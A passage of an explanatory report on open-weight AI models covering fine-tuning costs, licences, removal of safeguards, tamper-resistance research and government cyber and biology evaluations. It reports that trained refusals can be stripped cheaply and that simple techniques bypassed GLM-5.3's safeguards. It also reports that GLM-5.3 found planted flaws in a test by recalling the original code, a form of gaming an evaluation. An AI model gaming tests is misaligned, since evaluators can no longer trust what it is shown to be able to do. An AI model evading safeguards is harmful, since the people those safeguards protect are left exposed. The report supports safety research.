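| Kimi K3, rank-1 LoRA on the experts | 1.6 TB | 32 H100s | $64 | 65 minutes |
| Kimi K3, full fine-tuning | 45 TB | 560 H100s | $1,120 | 6 minutes |

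The computation for fine-tuning K3 with LoRA costs about $70. Most people would pay more, because they would first have to load 1.56 TB of weights and find or write software that can train on K3's format. A full day on the same machines costs $1,536. Full fine-tuning takes only a few minutes of computing but requires 560 linked processors.

Reinforcement learning costs far more because the model generates its own training material. Half a million attempts of 20,000 tokens each would total 10 billion tokens, which would cost $150,000 to generate at Moonshot AI's price of $15 per million output tokens. Updating the weights would add roughly $70,000 under the table's assumptions. A company that generated the tokens on its own processors might pay much less.

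Customers can also rent a training service that runs the processors for them. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, sells one and charges only for what customers run. Its *Introducing Ember-1* (2026) reports more than 50 training experiments on this service for a single model, so the price of one successful run can be a small part of a project's cost.

### Who builds on open models

Qwen is the most popular starting point for modified models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, compared with 82,506 from Google's models. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Many of these are not substantially new models, since the count appears to include quantized copies.

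*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a narrower count, which excludes copies in the formats people use to run models on their own computers and any model with five or fewer downloads. By this count, Qwen accounted for 69 per cent of new derived models in February 2026 and Meta's Llama for 11 per cent. The count relies on a label that uploaders add to name the base model, so it misses private models and unlabelled public ones.

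Cursor's Composer 2 was one such private model. Cursor released it in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's Lee Robinson later said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. By that account and Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5, Cursor would have used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as Moonshot AI used for K2.5. Composer 2.5 uses the same base.

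Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin, has used reinforcement learning to train three models from Moonshot AI's weights. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes the second.

| Cognition's model | Base | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7, July 2026 | Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1% → 42.3% | 72.7% → 81.5% |
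| SWE-2, September 2026 | Kimi K3 | 44.2% → 50.0% | 88.3% → 92.8% |

SWE-2 came out 45 days after K3's weights. Moonshot AI had already given both base models extensive reinforcement learning for coding, so these gains suggest that developers release models with room for improvement. However, Cognition ran the tests itself, using its own benchmark, FrontierCode.

The third model, also based on K3, appeared in November. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports a score of 50.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with 24.2 for SWE-2 and 59.7 for Moonshot AI's own Kimi K3.1. SWE-2.1 did better than K3.1 on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, scoring 41.3 per cent to K3.1's 19.9. It also scored 27.3 per cent on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 12.1 for SWE-2. Cognition had trained SWE-2.1 to improve general ability and performance on long coding tasks, so training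 for one purpose can evidently strengthen a more dangerous skill.

Ember-1 is also a modified K3. Raschka lists the same total and active parameter counts for both, and Fireworks AI confirms that it built Ember-1 on K3. Fireworks AI's customers complained that K3's long reasoning made automated coding expensive. Reasoning can account for more than 90 per cent of K3's tokens, and its lower reasoning settings reduced quality too much. Fireworks AI trained Ember-1 to reason more briefly, and claims that this cut the reasoning by 35 to 50 per cent without reducing accuracy. The team in the earlier example, which pays $1,500 a month for K3's output, would save $600 a month if it used 40 per cent fewer tokens at the same price per token.

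Ember-1, one of the trillion-parameter models in Raschka's list for 2026, is derived from another on the list. Its weights do not seem to be public. PyTorchKR's *Ember-1* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, marks the model as unreleased, while Fireworks AI offers it through its own service.

### What the licences require

| Licence | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
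| Apache 2.0 | GPT-OSS | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | As MIT, but very large products must display "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | As above with "Kimi K3", and large hosting businesses need a separate agreement |

MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell a model. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' patents, but a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses those rights. None of the four licences requires a company to publish its modified weights, so Cognition and Fireworks AI can build closed models from open ones.

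K2's licence, as reproduced in AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, grants permission in the standard MIT wording. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the paragraph that Moonshot AI added for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes K3's terms as a modified MIT licence, but the Kimi K3 License has its own name and a new restriction. The restriction applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which let other people run or fine-tune language models with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have a combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, the business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before it uses K3 or a derived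 model commercially.

This restriction is broader than summaries suggest, because the $20 million threshold counts all of a group's revenue, not just revenue from hosting. The agreement is also needed for "any commercial purpose", so a cloud company that hosts other models could need one to put K3 in its own product. Interconnected, a newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

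The rule on displaying the name carries over from K2. Its revenue threshold is much higher, at $20 million a month, and revenue alone can trigger it. Thunder Compute's summary mentions only the threshold of 100 million users, which could mislead a company that has fewer users but exceeds the revenue threshold.

Most other users face neither requirement. The licence exempts internal use if no third party gets access to the model, its outputs or its abilities. It also exempts use through Moonshot AI's own products or its certified partners. A product that offers K3 only within specific features doesn't count as a hosting business, and neither does a service that only passes requests to another host. The licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't list banned uses, and it doesn't forbid training other models on K3's answers.

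K3's terms don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source because large hosting businesses have to ask permission. Willison credits Moonshot AI with consistently calling the model "open weight" instead of "open source". Other developers add different conditions. MiniMax's licence from early 2025 required anyone distributing a derived model to begin its name with "MiniMax".

### What a licence can enforce

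A licence is easiest to enforce against a company with a known address, paying customers and something to lose. If a large cloud platform offered K3 without an agreement, Moonshot AI could notice the public listing, ask the platform to stop, and sue if it refused. On the day of K3's release, OpenRouter listed seven providers of the model, and Willison noted that most charged the same prices as Moonshot AI. Hosts that want early technical help or the next model also have a reason to cooperate.

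Licence breaches are harder to find when a company hides the model inside its own product. The K3 licence gives Moonshot AI no right to inspect a user's systems, so it would have to rely on outside evidence, such as a tokenizer it recognises. This can work, as when Cursor's use of K2.5 came to light after Moonshot AI's employees examined Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).

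Cursor's reported revenue of more than $2 billion a year is about $167 million a month, eight times the level at which K2's licence requires a product to display the model's name. But Moonshot AI did not accuse Cursor of a breach. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it congratulated the company and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. That agreement may have replaced the public terms, including the naming requirement. After public criticism, a Cursor founder called the omission a mistake and promised to name the base model next time.

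Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects weights, which come out of an automated training process. If it doesn't, Moonshot AI would have to rely on contract law to enforce the K3 licence, and a contract generally binds only people who have accepted its terms. The licence doesn't say which country's law applies or how Moonshot AI could end someone's permission.

A licence has almost no effect on someone who downloads an unofficial copy of a model and runs it privately. Moonshot AI, for example, would be unlikely to learn that someone was using K3 this way. The K3 licence requires users to obey the law, but someone who plans to commit fraud with the model is already willing to break the law against fraud, which is a stronger prohibition than the licence.

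## What becomes of safeguards once weights are public

A licence can't stop someone who privately runs a model to cause harm, so any protection against that person has to be in the weights. Developers of hosted models have other options. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The table shows the main safeguards on a hosted service and what happens to each when people can download the model.

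| Safeguard | On a hosted service | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Present at first, but removable |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block harmful prompts and answers | Absent, or easy to switch off |
| Account checks | The provider can verify customers and ban them | None |
| Monitoring | The provider can look for patterns of misuse | None |
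| Withdrawal and correction | The provider can replace the model for everyone | Affects future downloads only |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | The model can't recall what it never learned | Remain until someone fills them |

People can remove a model's trained refusals cheaply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open text models for this purpose. Pruning, quantization and fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident, so a company that adapts or compresses a model should test its refusals again afterwards.

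A company that hosts an open model can restore most of the outer safeguards by filtering prompts, checking accounts and replacing faulty versions. This matters for a model as large as Kimi K3, which most people can use only through a host. But each host decides which safeguards to apply, and a determined user can avoid them all by renting processors and loading the weights.

### A release can't be undone

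In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with the open-model developer Z.ai, warns that a flaw in a popular base model can persist in the products built on it until each company adopts the fix. A company may have to repeat its fine-tuning to do so, because an adapter trained on the old weights may perform badly on the corrected ones.

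Attack methods also improve after a release, while the downloaded weights stay the same, so a safeguard that works on release day also has to withstand every attack invented later. A developer that is unsure can keep a model closed and release the weights later, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A refusal hides knowledge that the model still has. If the model never acquired the knowledge, removing the refusal reveals nothing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology with some relevance to weapons. The team, which included researchers from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

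The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90 per cent of the training documents passed this check and needed no further review.
2. A small model read the remaining documents and estimated whether each contained the unwanted material or just ordinary biology.

The second stage used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped this stage and discarded every document the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of those in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. A looser version used both stages in the final phase and removed about 5 per cent of the documents there.

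O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46 per cent on it by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

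The team then tried to teach the models the biology that the filter had kept from them, using 305 million tokens of relevant text over about 10,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after initial training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid those defences, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing biology.

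Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle by itself. The attack took 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $70 at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charges for an H100, and an attacker who can pay that can probably pay ten times as much. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and material about real weapons would take rarer expertise to produce than a harmless substitute. They did not measure how much material an attacker would need. If they are right, filtering would stop most casual misusers but not a government or a well-funded group with its own biologists.

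### What filtering leaves open

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. A person could supply such text by hand or connect the model to a search tool that finds it.

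O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing when one abstract contains the answer, but less so when a task requires combining dozens of papers that a novice could not follow. A model that has no knowledge of a field might also be worse at finding and judging sources, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

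Whether filtering training data works also depends on whether the harm requires specific knowledge. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. Abusive language doesn't require rare facts, and filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to misuse. In cybersecurity, fixing a flaw in a program requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive knowledge.

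The team also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping the model would learn errors instead of facts. This did not work, and in many cases it raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them the field's vocabulary.

### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before training. Researchers have also tried to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model already has, which they call unlearning, and to make the suppression hard to reverse.

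One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, works on activations, the intermediate results inside the network. In outline, it minimises:

loss = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖ + max(0, cos(h(y), h₀(y)))

Here x is a harmless text and y a harmful one, h₀ gives the original model's activations and h the new ones. The first term keeps the processing of harmless text as it was. The second measures how closely the new activations for harmful text align with the old ones, reaching zero when the two are at right angles. The aim is to scramble the model's processing of harmful text. A variant called latent adversarial training also disturbs the activations during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite this.

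Another approach includes the attack in the training. The program simulates tampering with a copy of the model, measures how much harmful ability the copy has regained, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less:

loss = error on harmless tasks(θ) + harmful ability(A(θ))

Here θ is the model's weights, and A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods each draw A from a narrow class of attacks. This is a weakness because an attacker can use a different kind.

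Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues put the best result in tests by other researchers at several hundred training steps, and many defences fail within dozens. Part of the difference is that developers count examples rather than steps, and a step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples a step, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

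These failures probably happen because training applied after pretraining changes how a model uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself. The old connections remain, and a little more training can bring them back into use. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning. That would also explain why training on encyclopaedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

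The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* and the several hundred in outside tests are not directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own defence. They also applied the same attacks to circuit breaking, so filtering's advantage over circuit breaking is more credible than the 10,000-step figure.

The two methods can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Filtering alone could not make models much worse at answering questions from a supplied abstract, but adding circuit breaking did. No combination worked when the team both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

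### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't be sure its safeguards will last can test what the model can do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of processor time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they produced a version that almost never refused. They also trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

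OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that the tests addressed. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level that OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. To answer it, Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. For that, they compared the modified model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 reasoning model.

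| Test | Result for the modified GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test, below it on three |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar to o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | A slight gain, within the margin of error, and still below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, and none for o3 either |

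OpenAI concluded that the modified model did not reach the High capability level, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. These changes helped less with hacking because the original model had not refused the test tasks and browsing was rarely useful. Most failures in hacking came from poor general habits, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a good approach too early.

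The comparison probably overstates how dangerous GPT-OSS was relative to other open models, because Wallace and colleagues gave harmful training only to GPT-OSS. The absolute result may understate the danger, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Most of the tests also measure single steps that an attacker might find difficult, rather than the ability to carry out a whole attack.

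Another problem with judging each release against existing open models is that small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each score three points above the last, each looks like a small change, but the total increase is 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself, and its own advisory group reviewed the findings. Outsiders with enough money can now repeat the tests on the published weights, but it is too late for their results to affect the decision to release them. Still, in a 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues said they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

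### Has filtering worked at frontier scale?

Nobody has published a demonstration. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have about a four-hundredth of K3's parameters. Their training took roughly:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion = 2.3 × 10²² operations

Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about 250 times as high. O'Brien and colleagues also did not train their models to follow instructions or reason at length, and they leave the question of scale to later research.

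A larger model might need a stricter filter, because every filter misses some documents and a larger model could learn more from each of them. Such a model might also infer missing facts from harmless material. Casper and colleagues treat both possibilities as unresolved. But stricter filtering that discards whole documents loses a lot of useful text along with the occasional dangerous passage, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead.

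Deciding what to remove is also difficult, since it requires accurate labels for an enormous amount of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates some labeling mistakes. During training, it steers the unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights, which the developer then deletes. Tse and colleagues say researchers have so far shown such methods to work only at small scale.

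The evidence from GPT-OSS, a much larger model, is ambiguous. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. But a model can still learn a fact from the data that remains, so this result is weak evidence of whether the filter for hazardous material worked.

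*DETER* (2026) gives a more pessimistic picture of filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After filtering, its largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. *DETER* also tests suppression, which pushes the model away from learning the subject during the original training. Suppression raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01 per cent of the tokens used in that training.

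These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two experiments measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, which probably takes much less training text than learning the specialised facts in WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model in *DETER* was also trained on only about 21 billion tokens, so there was less knowledge to catch up on. Even so, the gap shows how much a claim of tamper resistance depends on the test. *DETER* does not claim that its results carry over to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

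### Is a small model safer because it knows less?

Small models are safer in one respect. Removing a model's refusals only exposes abilities it already has, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards was wider for larger models. A model that fits on a Raspberry Pi is bad at recalling specialised facts, so an attacker gains less by modifying it.

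The advantage shrinks when the user supplies the facts. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that answered questions from abstracts would take up about 3.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, which fits in the memory of an 8 GB Raspberry Pi. Small models are also improving. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level.

Far more people can run and modify a small model than a large one, and nobody would notice them doing it. Only people who can rent or buy a cluster can tamper privately with a model as large as K3, but it only has to be done once. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done so themselves. Those people would still need hardware that can hold the model, or a host willing to run the altered version.

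The experimental evidence for filtering training data is strongest for small models, where filtering is also most needed because someone running a model at home has no host to apply other safeguards. Developers of small models could adopt it now with little extra computation. If they use distillation, they would also have to filter the larger model's answers, because the small model could otherwise learn from those answers what had been filtered out of its ordinary training text.

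## What tests show about misuse and defence

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. It can be written as a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

expected harm = people who try × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 people try to break into company networks with existing tools and 2 per cent, or 20, succeed. A new model raises the success rate to 2.5 per cent. If the same 1,000 people use it, the release adds five break-ins, even though all 25 successful intruders used the model. If another 1,000 people also try because of the model, the total rises to 50 and the release adds 30. Newcomers account for 25 of those 30, and laboratory tests cannot measure how many newcomers there will be.

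The result depends on what the "without" case includes. Someone who can't download the newest open model still has search engines, older open models and closed models with their safeguards on. Most published tests compare models with each other, so they measure only part of the second factor, the chance of success. The subtraction should also count attacks that defenders prevent because they have the model too.

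### The lag in hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The first of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

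At all four levels of difficulty on these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulated a company network with about 20 computers and an attack of 32 steps, from first access to data theft. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

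AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. The score also doesn't show whether a model that gets stuck on step 11 lacked the technical skill or lost track of a long plan.

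The open models cost less to run, though AISI used list prices and ran them through other hosts, so real costs may differ:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on the network, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

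V4-Pro's low price matters most for short tasks it can do reliably, because an attacker could attempt the same task against about 45 targets for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. AISI also measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February that this length doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the lag is worth a factor of:

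2^(4 ÷ 4.7) = 1.8 to 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) = 2.8

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose well above the trend in April, so each month that open models lag behind may now mean a larger gap in ability than before. AISI warns that it can't predict from its comparison whether open models will make a similar jump.

### What Kimi K3 could do

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published the results four days before Moonshot AI released the weights. The table combines figures from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with The Decoder's figure of 76 per cent for the American models.

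| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws through which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | – | 1 in 10 | up to 7 in 10 |

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known flaw it is given into a working attack. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. TechInformed explains that the score counts progress through 16 stages, so K3 could score 32 per cent without finishing an attack. K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine.

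K3's one complete run in ten attempts on the network is harder to interpret. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert somebody. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its designers built in a route to the goal, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

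K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models were also tested with their safeguards off, which is the right way to measure ability. But those results are the wrong baseline for marginal risk, because a criminal who uses the American models through the public service has to get past the safeguards. GLM-5.2 was probably the better comparison for such a criminal in July, and K3 was a clear but limited improvement on it.

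Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reached a similar view after running K3 on its own hardware. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, which consists of long attacks with many dependent stages. GLM-5.2 had completed none. K3 produced no confirmed result on FrontierCyber, where models look for flaws in real software. Irregular attributes the remaining gap between K3 and closed models more to K3's lower reliability over long tasks than to a lack of security knowledge.

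### GLM-5.3 and the disputed size of the gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of what the model could do, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Several organisations have since tested it, including Japan's AI Safety Institute, which found it more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, as reported in the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

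The most detailed results come from Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on the ExploitBench flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 completed four of 100 harder tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 completed none. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser, in drivers and in the software of network devices.

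Mythos Preview's 14 per cent is far below the 20 of 41 (49 per cent) that AISI and CAISI reported for the leading American models. The two results probably come from different models, budgets or settings. GLM-5.3 matched a closed model from April on this benchmark, but that does not mean it matches the best closed models of August.

Irregular found a larger gap. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in separate assessments GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, though the sets of scenarios differed.

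Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code reproduced from memory. A model that can reproduce the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't work for a flaw that was in the program from the start. Tests with planted flaws may therefore overstate a model's ability to find previously unknown ones. The unknown flaws found in Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 can find such flaws too, at least with expert help.

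Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ accordingly:

| Source | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month lag for GLM-5.2 follows from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the model's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's. All the estimates from 2026 fall between four and seven months.

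GLM-5.3 refuses some requests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests and never worked against Claude. Anthropic makes Claude and so has an interest in this comparison, but Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its 13 scenarios. How reliably the model refuses mainly affects casual users, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

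### What closed models can do now

Closed models have advanced again. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with modern protections and no route to the goal deliberately built in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

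The test still favoured the attacker in several ways. Nobody monitored the network, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip part of the intended route. But Zero Energy is much closer to a well-run company than the network used to test K3 and GLM-5.2, which was vulnerable by design.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one would reach its level between January and April 2027. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model. Anthropic reports that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Users remain exposed to a flaw until the software's owner fixes it and they install the fix, which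 can take longer than seven months with old equipment.

### Biology: a trial with novices

The clearest evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Together the tasks stood in for reverse genetics, a set of methods that starts from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants could use language models, while the others had only the internet.

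This design measures marginal risk directly, because the internet group shows what people can do without the models. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

Only a handful of people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or disadvantage. It doesn't show that the models were useless for individual steps. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack and might gain more from good advice.

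The models in the trial also date from mid-2025. By April 2026 the best open model had matched a closed model from November 2025 on general benchmarks, so the trial is out of date for both open and closed models.

By contrast, the summary of AISI's own December 2025 report by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, claims that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. It also claims that they outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. The two findings can both be true, because a model may help someone through one procedure without getting them through a sequence of several, where a sample contaminated in the second week can ruin the work of the eighth.

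The disagreement is about whether novices are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge or by a lack of practice at the bench. A model that answers expert questions should help a great deal with missing knowledge but less with missing practice. For the models tested, the trial's results favour the view that lack of practice is the main obstacle. Newer models could still change the result, perhaps by analysing photographs of failed experiments and explaining what went wrong.

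The evidence on open models in particular is more limited. For example, OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS before its release measured answers to questions, not laboratory work. They support a claim about what the model knows, but the trial found it uncertain how far such knowledge affects what a person can do.

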